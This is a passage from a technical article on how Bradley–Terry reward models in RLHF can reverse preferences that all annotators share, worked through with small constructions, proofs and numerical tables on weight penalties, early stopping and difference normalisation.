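The published version places a at (−ε, δε) rather than (−ε, 2ε), where δ is between 0 and 1, and gives the majority the weights (1, 1). Under those weights a scores −ε + δε, which is negative because δ is below 1, so the majority prefers b to a. A footnote gives this score as (1 − δ)ε, which has the wrong sign.

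As printed, the example contains no reversal. Eleven annotators would prefer b, four would prefer a, and the fitted reward would also rank b above a. The theorem is still true. Nasipuri and colleagues say in a footnote that the proof contains an incorrect parameter value and that correcting it proves the theorem, though they don't print the correction.

The first of two easy changes is to raise δ above 1, for instance to 2, as in the example here. The printed proof limits δ because its bounds allow the second weight to be positive, in which case a large δ could lift a above b. In the example with eleven annotators out of fifteen, even the most favourable threshold w would allow δ only up to about 0.59. But when the loss is strictly convex and the core optimum has c above b, as in Bradley–Terry fitting, d lies exactly halfway between b and c and the second weight is zero, so any positive δ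 is safe.

The other repair keeps the responses unchanged and changes the majority's weights to (1, K), with K large enough that Kδ exceeds 1. Response a then scores (Kδ − 1)ε, which is positive, and the rest of the majority's ranking stays as printed. With δ = 0.5, for example, K = 3 is enough. This works for every loss in the theorem because the fit depends on the annotators' rankings, not on their weights. The proof uses the weights only to show that the rankings are linear, so nothing after that step has to change.

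Hollender and Kraiczy avoid the problem in their retelling by requiring only that the copy lie to the left of the original and that both groups prefer it. With weights (1, 1), this means the copy must lie farther above the original than to its left.

### A simulation with noisy labels

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran the repaired construction with sampled data. The settings were ε = 0.01, δ = 2 and a 60% majority, with 5 to 2,000 labels per pair and thirty runs for each label count. The Bradley–Terry reward ranked b above a in a larger share of runs as the number of labels increased, and in every run at 2,000 labels per pair.

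The reversal became more reliable with more data, as expected if the fitting rule causes it rather than a shortage of labels. A calculation without noise also gives the reversal. At p = 0.6, the core weights are about (0.27, 0), and the first-order estimate for ε = 0.01 puts the reward of a about 0.002 below that of b. With only a few labels per pair, sampling noise can easily hide a gap that small.

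The labels weren't unanimous, though. Rawat added Bradley–Terry noise at a scale of 50. If the scale multiplies differences in reward, an annotator who values a at 0.01 more than b picks a only 62% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62. The annotators all preferred a, but only a modest majority of their labels would have favored it. The simulation therefore tests a slightly different failure from the one in the theorem, with a weaker signal on the pair a and b.

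### Whether the reversed pair can come first

In the same simulation, the Bradley–Terry reward and the alternative rule that Ge and colleagues propose usually both ranked c first. The reversed pair, a and b, was at the bottom. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that the example matters in practice. A language model trained on the rewards in the table above would learn to produce c and would seldom give a or b, so its preference between them would make little difference.

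However, the position at the bottom depends on the details of the construction. Suppose c, d and b stay where they are, but the eleven annotators rank b first and c last, and the four do the opposite. The core weights become (−ln 2, 0), and b now has the highest reward of the three. Suppose also that a is at (ε, 2ε), c′ and d′ are as before, and the weights are (−4, 3) for the eleven and (1, 1) for the four. Then a scores 2ε with the eleven and 3ε with the four, against 0 for b, so everyone still prefers a to b. Under the core weights, a scores −ε ln 2. For small enough ε, the same continuity argument applies, and the fitted reward ranks b above all five other responses, including a.

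The gap in reward is still tiny, and a and b are still near-copies of each other, but Halpern and colleagues point out that the second step of RLHF can magnify the gap. When developers let the language model move far from its starting point, a small difference in reward can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another. This has almost no effect on what the language model produces when the reversed pair is at the bottom, but it moves probability from a to b when the pair is at the top.

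The construction does not need six responses either. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, duplicating a single point is enough, which reduces the number to four.

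## Four responses and three annotators: the smallest case with linear annotators

Hollender and Kraiczy presented a smaller reversal, with four responses, two features and three annotators, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their theorem covers rewards that are polynomials in the features, including linear rewards, which have degree one. With linear annotators and complete comparisons, a reversal requires at least four responses, and with four responses it requires at least three annotators.

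### Rewards first, features second

Let the two features be helpfulness and harmlessness. Two annotators care only about helpfulness, so their weights are (1, 0), and the third cares only about harmlessness, with weights (0, 1). They rank the responses from best to worst as follows:

- the two helpfulness annotators: d, c, a, b;
- the harmlessness annotator: a, b, c, d.

All three prefer a to b, and they split two to one on the other five pairs.

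As in the six-response construction, response a is a near-copy of b. That construction also included copies of c and d, because duplicating b alone would have shifted the optimum. Here, Hollender and Kraiczy allow the shift. They first work out which rewards fit best when a and b coincide, then choose features for c and d that make a linear reward produce those values.

Let a and b both have reward 0, and write u for the reward of c and v for the reward of d. Each of c and d meets the double point twice and the other once, so their win surpluses are zero when

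2(2/3 − σ(u)) + (1/3 − σ(u − v)) = 0,

2(2/3 − σ(v)) + (2/3 − σ(v − u)) = 0.

Adding the two equations gives σ(u) + σ(v) = 4/3, and the solution is u ≈ 0.521 and v ≈ 0.876.

The order 0 < u < v follows from the equations, which rearrange to σ(u) = 1/3 + σ(v − u)/2 and σ(v) = 1 − σ(v − u)/2. If v were at most u, then σ(v − u) would be at most 1/2. That would make σ(u) at most 7/12 and σ(v) at least 3/4, so v would exceed u, a contradiction. Hence v is larger than u, which puts σ(u) above 7/12 and makes u positive. Hollender and Kraiczy prove the same order for any majority share and for every differentiable loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and rising at zero. Their theorem does not cover the hinge loss, which is not strictly convex, but the theorem of Ge and colleagues does.

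Now for the features. Hollender and Kraiczy aim for the weights (−1, −1), so the features of c have to add up to −0.521 and those of d to −0.876. Their recipe gives a response with target reward r the features (1 + r, −1 − 2r). With b at the origin, this produces

b = (0, 0), c = (1.521, −2.042), d = (1.876, −2.752).

Response d is the most helpful and the least harmless, as the rankings require. These three points don't lie on a line, so (−1, −1) is the only pair of weights that gives c and d their best rewards (up to rounding in the third decimal).

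Both weights are negative, although no annotator dislikes either feature. This happens because the best fit puts d's reward 1.68 times as far above b's as c's is. Rewarding helpfulness alone would make that ratio 1.876/1.521 ≈ 1.23, and penalising harmlessness alone would make it 2.752/2.042 ≈ 1.35. Rewarding helpfulness while penalising harmlessness gives a ratio between these two. A linear reward that ranks c above b can therefore reach 1.68 only if it penalises both features.

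### Separating a from b

If a is at (δ, δ), with δ small and positive, it is now slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than b. Every annotator therefore prefers it to b, and the rankings are the ones listed above. Under the weights (−1, −1), however, a scores −2δ and b scores 0.

The weights change slightly when a changes, so the proof has to show that they stay close to (−1, −1). Hollender and Kraiczy first restrict each weight to the range from −2 to 2. They then use Berge's maximum theorem, as in the six-response case, to show that every optimum in that range is within 1/2 of (−1, −1) when δ is small enough. Such an optimum lies strictly inside the range, and because the loss is convex, it is also the optimum over all weights.

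How small δ must be is easiest to see from the rewards of c and d. The point (1, 1) equals 13.04c − 10.04d, so for any weights

r(a) = δ × (13.04 r(c) − 10.04 r(d)).

Response a therefore scores below b exactly when r(d) exceeds about 1.30 times r(c). At δ = 0, r(d) is 1.68 times r(c), so the condition holds with some margin.

As δ grows, the pair a and b eats into that room. The model starts by predicting an even split on a pair that all three annotators decide the same way, and this residual of one half pushes r(c) up and r(d) down. The push is δ × (6.52, −5.02). Response a has also slipped 2δ below b, which changes its comparisons with c and d and adds δ × (−0.47, −0.42). The total is about δ × (6.05, −5.43). Dividing by the curvature of the loss, the matrix with rows (0.710, −0.242) and (−0.242, 0.657), gives

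r(c) ≈ 0.521 + 6.5δ, r(d) ≈ 0.876 − 5.9δ, r(a) ≈ −2δ + 144δ².

By this first-order estimate the reversal lasts until δ ≈ 0.014. Minimising the full loss numerically puts the end at about 0.0134.

At δ = 0.005 the fitted weights are about (−0.57, −0.70), and the four responses come out like this:

| Response | Features | Fitted reward | Observed wins | Predicted wins | Win surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
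| d | (1.876, −2.752) | 0.849 | 2.000 | 1.975 | +0.025 |
| c | (1.521, −2.042) | 0.556 | 1.667 | 1.700 | −0.033 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.667 | 1.166 | −0.499 |
| a | (0.005, 0.005) | −0.006 | 1.667 | 1.160 | +0.507 |

The surpluses, multiplied by the features, sum to zero in both coordinates, so this is the optimum. The surplus of a exceeds that of b by 1.006, barely more than the minimum of 1. Weights that gave a and b equal rewards would raise the loss by only about 0.003 per annotator, on a total of 3.9.

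The gap in reward between a and b is tiny, but the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are both negative and not tiny. Any new response that is better than another on both features would therefore score lower, and a larger improvement would lower the reward more.

The fit also fails pairwise majority consistency. The majority's ranking is d, c, a, b, and the weights (1, 0) would return it.

### Is the example as fragile as it looks?

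The choice of coordinates is much of the reason that a threshold of 0.0134, next to features of size 2, looks too small to matter in real data. Any invertible linear change of the features leaves the set of possible rewards unchanged, so the fitted rewards stay the same too. In coordinates where c is (1, 0) and d is (0, 1), response a is at δ × (13.04, −10.04), and the reversal lasts until a reaches about (0.17, −0.13). Distances between responses therefore mean little here, unless something outside the loss fixes the scale of the features.

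These coordinates also allow an example with rounder numbers and the same four rankings. Let

b = (0, 0), c = (1, 0), d = (0, 1), a = (0.12, −0.10),

with weights (10, 11) for two annotators and (−1, −3) for the third. The two give d, c, a and b the scores 11, 10, 0.1 and 0. The third gives a, b, c and d the scores 0.18, 0, −1 and −3. The fitted weights are about (0.584, 0.819), so a scores 0.070 − 0.082 = −0.012 and b scores 0. Moving a further out in the same direction keeps the reversal until a is at about (0.23, −0.19), nearly a third as far from b as c and d are.

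Here both fitted weights are positive, so the signs of the weights depend on how the features are described. In both examples, the fitted weights lie outside the range of compromises between the annotators. Every mixture of two annotators' weights, with positive shares for both, preserves the preferences they agree on. With two features, weights that are not such a mixture reverse some direction that both annotators like. If a lies in that direction from b, both annotators prefer a, but the fitted model ranks b higher.

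### Three responses never suffice

For three responses that don't lie on a line, the linear fit is the same as the unrestricted one, so any finite optimum respects unanimous preferences. But a finite optimum may not exist. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, when every pair has been compared, an unrestricted reward has a finite optimum exactly when a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. If everyone prefers a to b and c is the only other response, the chain from b back to a must run through c, so somebody must rank b above c and somebody must rank c above a. If all three annotators rank a, b, c in that order, there is no such chain, and the rewards grow without bound.

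A slightly longer argument also covers these cases. It uses the convention of Ge and colleagues, who accept a ranking only if weights arbitrarily close to optimal produce it. If b's reward is at least as high as a's, we can raise a's reward by t and lower b's by t. The loss per annotator then changes at the rate −(s(a) − s(b)), where s is the win surplus. Response a has at least one more observed win than b, and it has no more predicted wins than b as long as its reward is no higher. The loss therefore falls at a rate of at least 1 until the two rewards are equal.

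Past that point the loss falls more slowly, but the change is gradual. The gap between a and b changes by 2t, which adds at most 1 to the curvature. Each comparison of a or b with one of the other m − 2 responses adds at most 1/4. The total curvature is therefore at most m/2, so the loss still drops by at least t − (m/4)t², which is 1/m at t = 2/m. With three responses, rewards that fail to put a above b have a loss at least 1/3 per annotator above the infimum, whether or not an optimum exists.

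If the three responses lie on a line, every linear annotator ranks them from one end to the other. Agreement on a single pair fixes the direction, so annotators who all prefer a to b agree on every pair. A larger weight in that direction always lowers the loss, and the model ranks everything correctly. The same reasoning applies to any number of responses on a line, so one feature is never enough for a reversal with linear annotators. It doesn't apply to the preference for medium length in an earlier example, because that preference wasn't linear.

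### At least two more responses than features

The bound of 1/m holds for any number of responses, provided the linear reward can raise the reward of a and lower that of b without changing the others. With d features, it can do this for up to d + 1 responses in general position. Nasipuri and colleagues use this term to mean that no three responses lie on a line in feature space, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to d + 1 responses. A reversal in general position therefore needs at least d + 2 responses. For two features this minimum is four, the number of responses in the example.

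The equations for the win surpluses give the same count. They have a nonzero solution exactly when the responses are aligned in a special way, which in general position requires at least d + 2 responses. With fewer responses in general position, a linear reward can also produce every ranking, so no reversal is unavoidable.

The bound requires the responses to be in general position. If we add a third feature equal to zero to all four responses in the example, the reversal still occurs, because the responses still lie in a plane. The relevant quantity is the number of dimensions the responses span, which can be smaller than the number of features.

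For a real reward model, the count includes the responses to all prompts, because the same weights score every response. Four responses to one prompt, described by 768 features in general position, could not produce a reversal if they were the only training data. A reversal becomes possible once the training data also includes a few thousand responses to other prompts.

### One annotator, or two who count equally

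A single linear annotator never produces a reversal, however many features there are. Her own weights rank every pair correctly, and scaling them up brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Any weights that reverse or tie a pair give a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on that pair alone. This argument holds only if the weights can grow without limit.

Two annotators who count equally cannot cause a reversal either if there are only two features. If their weights point in the same direction, they act as one annotator. If their weights point in opposite directions, they agree on nothing. In every other case, the scores the two annotators give to a response can replace its two features, because this is an invertible linear change. In the new coordinates the reward is

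r = φ₁ × (first annotator's score) + φ₂ × (second annotator's score).

If both agree that a beats b, then a − b has two positive coordinates, so we only need to show that φ₁ and φ₂ are positive.

For each pair on which the annotators agree, let D be the winner's coordinates minus the loser's. Both entries of D are positive. The model predicts less than full agreement, so the pair pulls the weights by a positive multiple of D. The sum of these pulls, P, therefore also has two positive entries.

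For each disputed pair, let E be the difference in coordinates, taken in the order that makes E₁ positive and E₂ negative. The observed share is exactly one half, and the model predicts σ(t), where t = φ₁E₁ + φ₂E₂. Since σ(t) − 1/2 has the same sign as t, it equals kt for some positive number k, and the pair pulls the weights by −kt × E. This pull moves t toward zero, whichever response the model favors.

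At the optimum the two sets of pulls balance, which gives P = Mφ, where M is the matrix

- first row: sum of kE₁², sum of kE₁E₂;
- second row: sum of kE₁E₂, sum of kE₂².

The diagonal entries are positive, and the other two are negative because E₁ and E₂ have opposite signs. If the disputed differences don't all point along one line, M has a positive determinant. Inverting a 2×2 matrix swaps the diagonal entries, changes the signs of the other two and divides by the determinant, so every entry of the inverse is then positive. Multiplying the inverse by P gives two positive weights, so the fit respects every unanimous preference.

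If the disputed differences do lie along one line, or no pair is disputed, the loss has no finite optimum as long as at least one pair is unanimous. Some direction with two positive weights keeps every disputed pair tied and widens the lead on every unanimous pair, so the loss approaches its lower limit as the weights grow in that direction. Weights that reverse a unanimous pair give a loss at least ln 2 above that limit, so again they are never close to optimal.

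In the four-response example at δ = 0.005, removing one of the two helpfulness annotators changes the fitted weights from (−0.57, −0.70) to about (0.41, 0.29), and a moves above b. When one annotator is on each side of a disputed pair, the pair only discourages a reward gap between its two responses. A second annotator on one side also pushes the fit towards the majority's choice, which raises one weight and lowers the other, so the two weights are no longer guaranteed to stay positive.

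### Two equal annotators and a third feature

The matrix argument covers two features only. With a third feature, the two annotators' scores supply just two of the three coordinates the model can use, and the conclusion itself fails. Five responses are enough to show it:

| Response | Features | First annotator's score | Second annotator's score | Win surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.05, −0.05, 0.04) | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.514 |
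| b | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −0.494 |
| c | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −2 | −0.026 |
| d | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | −3 | +0.026 |
| e | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −0.021 |

The annotators' weights are (3, 2, −1) and (−2, −3, −1). The first annotator ranks the responses c, d, a, b, e from best to worst, and the second ranks them a, b, e, c, d. Both prefer a to b. The fitted weights are about (0.03, −0.89, −1.32), so the reward is −0.007 for a and 0 for b. The surpluses multiplied by the features sum to zero in all three coordinates, apart from rounding.

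No example with two equal annotators can be smaller than this one. A linear model can assign any rewards to four responses that span three dimensions, and the argument for two features covers four responses that lie in a plane. A reversal with two equal annotators therefore needs at least five responses, and a reversal with four responses needs at least three annotators.

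## One annotator and a limit on the size of the weights

The minimum of four responses and three annotators applies when the weights can be as large as the fit requires. Training often keeps them smaller, because developers either penalise large weights or stop before the weights have finished growing. Hollender and Kraiczy show that if the weight vector must have length one, three responses and a single linear annotator are enough for a reversal.

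### Free weights satisfy a lone annotator

Take an annotator with weights (0.2, 1) and the responses

c = (1, 0), a = (−0.05, 0.05), b = (0, 0).

She scores c at 0.20, a at 0.04 and b at 0. A model with exactly her weights ranks all three pairs correctly, but the differences between its scores are so small that its loss is 1.89, only slightly below the 2.08 of a model that scores everything equally. Multiplying the weights by 20 reduces the loss to 0.43, and multiplying them by 200 reduces it to 0.0003. Any weights that tie or reverse a pair give a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a model trained with no limit on its weights ranks a above b.

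### A weight vector of length one

If θ₁² + θ₂² = 1, the model can choose only the direction of θ, which we measure as an angle from (1, 0) towards the second feature. The model ranks a above b only if θ₂ > θ₁, so the angle must be more than 45 degrees. It ranks c above a only if the angle is below about 87 degrees. Every direction between these two angles ranks all three responses correctly, including the annotator's own direction at 78.7 degrees.

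The direction with the lowest loss is at only 1.4 degrees:

| Direction | Loss on c over b | Loss on c over a | Loss on a over b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4° (best fit) | 0.313 | 0.300 | 0.718 | 1.332 |
| 45° (a and b tie) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 |
| 78.7° (annotator's own) | 0.600 | 0.618 | 0.674 | 1.891 |

The model puts nearly all of its limited weight length on the first feature, because both comparisons with c point almost exactly along it. Any length given to the second feature shrinks c's leads. Turning the weights from 1.4 to 45 degrees lowers the loss on a against b by 0.025 but raises the loss on the other two comparisons by 0.188. Over all directions, the loss varies by only 0.07 on a against b but by 1 on c against b, because a comparison's influence grows with the distance between its two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*,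 observed the same imbalance in real reward models, where close pairs received weak updates even when the model misranked them.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove the reversal for a = (−δ, δ) with δ small. As δ shrinks, the loss approaches 2 ln(1 + e^(−θ₁)) + ln 2, and the only unit vector that minimises this is (1, 0). So for small enough δ, the best direction is within 45 degrees of (1, 0), which places b above a. The reversal also holds for larger δ in the example. The annotator ranks c above a for any δ below 0.25, and even at 0.25 the best direction is less than 11 degrees from (1, 0).

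A looser limit eventually removes the reversal. To find where, look for the length at which the best weights have the form (u, u), so that a and b tie. Response c then leads both of them by u, and the three comparisons push the weights by

σ(−u) × (1, 0) + σ(−u) × (1.05, −0.05) + 1/2 × (−0.05, 0.05).

At the best point on the circle, this push must be parallel to the weights, so its two components must be equal. That requires 2.1σ(−u) = 0.05, which gives u = ln 41 ≈ 3.71 and a length of about 5.25. The model ranks b above a if the weights are shorter than this, and ranks all three responses correctly if they are longer.

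### A penalty on large weights

Developers rarely fix the length of the weights. They more often add a penalty, (λ/2)(θ₁² + θ₂²), to the loss. With the same annotator and responses, the fitted weights are as follows.

| λ | Fitted weights | Reward of a (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.66, 0.01) | −0.033 |
| 0.1 | (2.03, 0.21) | −0.091 |
| 0.01 | (3.47, 2.42) | −0.052 |
| 0.001 | (4.85, 16.96) | +0.605 |

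The tie occurs at the same weights as before, (3.71, 3.71). The push there is 1/42 in each coordinate, so a penalty of λ = (1/42)/3.71 ≈ 0.0064 balances it, and any stronger penalty reverses the preference.

Under a very strong penalty the direction is easy to work out. The weights stay near zero, where each comparison pushes them in proportion to winner minus loser, as in the length example. The three differences add up to

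(1, 0) + (1.05, −0.05) + (−0.05, 0.05) = (2, 0).

Response a won one comparison and lost one, so it cancels out of this sum, leaving 2c − 2b. The model therefore scores a by how far it lies in the direction from b to c. Starting from b, a lies slightly in the opposite direction, so it scores below b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an unrestricted reward ranks responses by their wins, with or without a penalty. The reversal occurs only with both the penalty and the shared weights.

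The reversal also depends on the units of the features. If we multiply the second feature by 20, so that a becomes (−0.05, 1), and divide the annotator's second weight by 20, her scores don't change, and neither does the set of rewards the model can produce. But the model can now raise a's reward with a much smaller weight, and the reversal requires λ above about 5.0 instead of 0.0064. Without a penalty, rescaling a feature has no effect on the fitted rewards, but a developer who adds a penalty has to consider how the features are scaled.

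### Stopping early

Gradient descent that starts from zero weights behaves much like a penalty. Its first step also follows the sum of winner minus loser, so it puts b above a immediately. With a step size of 1, ten steps take the weights to about (2.86, 0.19) and reduce the loss from 2.08 to 0.87. The reversal grows for roughly the first 25 steps, until a is about 0.15 below b. The second weight then starts to catch up with the first, and a overtakes b after roughly 170 steps. By then the model gives c a 99% chance of beating b, so the comparisons with c can lower the loss only slightly further.

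If training continues and some linear rule satisfies all the data, the weights grow without bound and turn towards the direction with the largest margin (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*). This direction makes the smallest lead as large as possible for a weight vector of a given length. In the example it is (1, 11), under which c leads a by as much as a leads b. Long training without a penalty therefore removes the reversal.

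Wu and colleagues also compare stopping early with adding a squared penalty. They pair t steps of size η with a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt), and prove that the two weight vectors never differ in direction by more than 45 degrees. That bound alone is too loose to determine which of a and b ranks first. In this example, the direction after ten steps is only about 2 degrees from the one for λ = 0.1. The threshold of 0.0064 corresponds to 156 steps, while gradient descent needs 170.

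Developers usually train real reward models only briefly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a single pass through the data as common practice, though it cites several recent projects that got strong results with two or more. Xie and colleagues trained for one pass over 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, or a little over 300 updates. That number can't be compared directly with the 170 steps in the example, because the effect of each update depends on the step size and the features. But such short training does show that developers don't normally train until the weights settle into their final direction.

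### Weight decay and reward centring

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that under plain gradient descent this is exactly equivalent to the squared penalty. Under AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the paper's analysis suggests that weight decay instead caps the size of each weight at 1/λ, but there is no proof that training converges to the capped solution. The experiments cover language-model pretraining and image classification, not reward models.

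Whether the reversal occurs also depends on the shape of the limit. If each weight is capped at M, with M below ln 81 ≈ 4.39, the best weights are (M, M), and a and b tie. If a moves to (−0.05, 0.04), the annotator still prefers it to b, but under these weights it scores −0.01M and the model again ranks it below b. A decay coefficient of 0.1 would set the cap at 10, which is too loose to cause a reversal in either version.

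Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained four reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss and measured the weight vector of the last layer. Its length was still about 1, roughly the same as at the start. This resembles the case of Hollender and Kraiczy, but here the training also fine-tuned the network underneath. The distance between the features of chosen and rejected responses grew throughout training, which raises the leads just as longer weights would. A short last layer therefore limits the leads only when the features stay frozen.

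To limit extreme rewards, Hong and colleagues propose penalising the squared sum of the rewards in each batch, which centres them around zero. If the reward includes an adjustable constant, centring a batch that contains all the data does not worsen the fit, because the constant can offset any shift. Without a constant, centring can cause a reversal by itself. In the example, b is at the origin and always scores 0, so forcing the three rewards to sum to zero makes a's reward the negative of c's. The best fit is then 0.76 for c, 0 for b and −0.76 for a, a much larger reversal than any in the table of penalties. Hong and colleagues used a milder penalty on networks that could adjust their features, so their models need not behave this way.

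### Disagreement as an implicit limit

With several annotators, disputed pairs can keep the weights finite without an imposed limit. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this implicit limit to a finite budget, used mostly on comparisons that are long or that point in common directions. Nasipuri and colleagues repeat the idea and add that scaling the weights up without bound would drive the loss to infinity, which does not happen with a single linear annotator.

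The comparison with a budget explains why the weights stop growing, but disagreement doesn't limit their length in the way a penalty does. In an example with the same three responses, two annotators have weights (0.2, 1) and a third has weights (−1, 1). The third ranks a first, b second and c last, so all three still prefer a to b, but they split two to one on both comparisons with c. The feature differences for these two disputed pairs span the plane, so the fit is finite. It gives a and c a reward of ln 5 ≈ 1.61 each and b a reward of 0. The weights are about (1.61, 33.8), more than six times as long as the limit at which the lone annotator's reversal disappeared.

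Disagreement restricts the leads on the disputed pairs. With three responses that don't lie on a line, the model can still choose all the leads freely, so it can make the second weight large enough to put a above b. In the four-response example, a's reward is a fixed combination of the rewards of c and d. The restriction causes a reversal there because lifting a above b means moving the rewards of c and d away from the values that best fit the disputed comparisons.

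The lone annotator's reversal disappears if developers weaken the penalty or train for longer, but the reversal in the four-response example does not. In that example, the first gradient step already puts b above a, and b is still above a at the optimum, where there is no penalty and further training changes nothing.

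## Comparisons in every direction: equal lengths prevent reversals, unequal lengths do not

The four-response reversal depends on which pairs the annotators compare. All the disputed comparisons run in nearly the same direction in feature space, and the only unanimous one is very short. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether developers could prevent reversals by choosing the comparisons, without changing the loss. They prove that a linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length. Reversals can still occur if the length varies with the direction.

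### What direction and length each decide

The dot product v·z is the sum of the products of matching entries of v and z. A linear annotator with weights v prefers x to y when v·(x − y) is positive. Only the direction of x − y affects her preference, because doubling the difference doubles v·(x − y) without changing its sign. The length does affect the loss, because it scales both the lead θ·(x − y) that the model gives x and the comparison's effect on the model's weights.

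This allows Pareto optimality to cover the whole feature space instead of a list of responses. Weights θ are Pareto optimal over all directions if, for every direction z,

v·z > 0 for every annotator's weights v implies θ·z > 0.

The condition includes pairs that nobody has compared, which is useful because a reward model mostly scores responses from outside its training data. For two annotators whose weights lie in a plane and are not opposite, θ must again be a mixture of their weights, pointing somewhere between them. A later section gives the test for any number of annotators.

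### The guarantee for equal lengths

In the idealised data of Hollender and Kraiczy, every difference has length one, every direction is equally common, and every annotator judges all of them. The loss is then

sum over annotators of the integral of ℓ(−θ·z) over all unit vectors z with v·z ≥ 0.

Their theorem requires a loss ℓ that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. At least two annotators must have weights that point in different directions. The loss then has a minimum, and every minimum is Pareto optimal over all directions. The Bradley–Terry and exponential losses qualify. The hinge loss has a kink, so the theorem as stated does not cover it, but the proof still works because it uses the slope only at zero. The condition on the annotators is needed because a single annotator's Bradley–Terry loss has no minimum.

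The proof starts with one annotator, whose weights are v. Rotating the data does not change their distribution, so her part of the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to v. Turning θ towards v therefore has the same effect on her loss as holding θ fixed and turning v towards it, to some v′ between v and θ. This changes her choice only on directions z with v′·z > 0 and v·z < 0. Because v′ is a sum of positive multiples of θ and v, θ·z must be positive on those directions. The model thus scores her new choice above her old one, so the loss on each of these comparisons falls from ℓ(θ·z) to ℓ(−θ·z).

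Now suppose θ·z is negative for some unit vector z that every annotator likes. Reflecting θ gives

θ′ = θ − 2(θ·z)z,

which has the same length as θ. For each annotator, v·θ′ exceeds v·θ by −2(θ·z)(v·z), which is positive. So θ′ is closer in angle to every annotator's weights and has a lower loss, and θ cannot be optimal. Hollender and Kraiczy reach the same conclusion with a different θ′, made by adding multiples of θ and z. A tie, θ·z = 0, is no exception, because a slightly different unanimous direction then scores below zero. Zero weights are not optimal either, since a small step in a unanimous direction lowers every annotator's loss.

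Because θ and θ′ have the same length, a penalty on large weights doesn't affect the argument. Such data would therefore also prevent the lone annotator's reversal when the weights are limited. Among all weight vectors of length one, the one in her own direction would have the lowest loss.

Lengths can vary as long as their distribution is the same in every direction and for every annotator, because averaging ℓ over the lengths then gives another loss that meets the theorem's conditions.

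Equal lengths do not prevent reversals of majority preferences. Suppose slightly more than half of the annotators have weights (1, 0) and the rest have (0, 1). When the comparisons cover every direction, only a positive multiple of (1, 0) agrees with the majority on all of them. But the fitted weights point along (1, 1) when the split is even, and they move only slightly when a few annotators change sides. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that agreement with the majority is desirable here, because the weights would then jump from one group's to the other's as the split crosses one half.

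### A slightly stretched circle

The counterexample keeps the directions uniform and changes only the lengths. Each comparison extends from the origin to an ellipse centered there, with semi-axes of 1 horizontally and 1 + η vertically. For small η, a comparison at angle φ to the horizontal has length R ≈ 1 + η sin²φ.

A fraction 1/2 + δ of the annotators have weights v = (1, 1), which point at 45 degrees. The others have weights that point in almost the opposite direction, at 225 − ω degrees, where ω is small. Both groups favor directions between 135 − ω and 135 degrees and disfavor the opposite directions. They disagree on all other directions.

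At the optimum, the residuals multiplied by the differences sum to zero, as for any linear Bradley–Terry fit. Let q(z) be the share of annotators who like direction z. Then

∫ R z (q(z) − σ(Rθ·z)) dz = 0.

The groups nearly cancel, so the weights are small and σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. The constant 1/2 drops out because opposite directions cancel. The remaining equation balances a pull against a resistance:

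- The pull is 2δ times the integral of Rz over the half circle that the majority likes. That integral is √2 × (1 + η/6, 1 + 5η/6).
- The resistance is a quarter of the integral of R² times the square of each coordinate, which is π(1 + η/2) for the first weight and π(1 + 3η/2) for the second.

Dividing one by the other gives weights proportional to

(1 − η/3, 1 − 2η/3).

The second weight is smaller than the first by a fraction η/3, so θ lies about η/6 radians clockwise of v. The region between the two groups lies counterclockwise of v, so θ is outside it. The stretch lowers the second weight because a longer comparison pulls the weights toward its own direction in proportion to its length, but resists that movement in proportion to its length squared.

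The small angle ω turns θ back by about ω/(4δ), because it adds a pull of about ω at right angles to v, compared with a pull of about 4δ along v. A reversal therefore requires ω/(4δ) < η/6. Hollender and Kraiczy set ω = δ², which makes the condition δ < 2η/3. On an unstretched circle, only the turn of ω/(4δ) remains, and θ stays inside the region, as the theorem requires.

For example, let η = 0.3 and let the groups have 55% and 45% of the annotators, so ω = 0.0025 radians, or 0.14 degrees. Solving the equation to third order in the weights gives weights of about (0.164, 0.154), which point 1.9 degrees clockwise of v. The model reverses every unanimous preference, but the groups agree on only about one comparison in 1,250. In each such pair, the model gives the worse response a 50.2% chance of winning. A larger majority or more uneven lengths would allow a wider band of unanimous directions.

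Hollender and Kraiczy stated the guarantee in the abstract of the conference version for data that cover the space uniformly, with no condition on length. The revised paper adds that condition and the ellipse. They used the language model GPT-6 to complete the proof of the counterexample and then verified the proof.

### Normalising the differences

The obvious remedy is to divide each difference by its length before computing the loss. This leaves linear annotators' preferences unchanged and removes the reversal in the four-response example. The difference between a and b then has length one, so that comparison influences the fit as much as any other. The disputed comparisons do little to counteract it because their differences are almost perpendicular to it.

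Normalising the difference is not the same as reweighting the loss. Xie and colleagues found that, in real preference data, the distance between the two responses in a pair depends on the task. It was smallest for pairs that test reasoning and larger for pairs about safety or general chat. Their method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the inverse of its distance but leaves the full distance inside the predicted lead. For one small model, this raised accuracy on the reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench from 75.4% to 80.7%. On the ellipse, however, NormBT would do worse, turning θ by η/4 instead of η/6, because the pull becomes equal in both coordinates while the resistance is still proportional to 1 + η/4 and 1 + 3η/4.

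Reversals can also occur when the differences have equal lengths but uneven directions. In the ellipse example, dividing the vertical feature by 1 + η gives every difference length one but concentrates the directions towards the horizontal. Like any change of units, this leaves the fitted rewards and their reversals unchanged.

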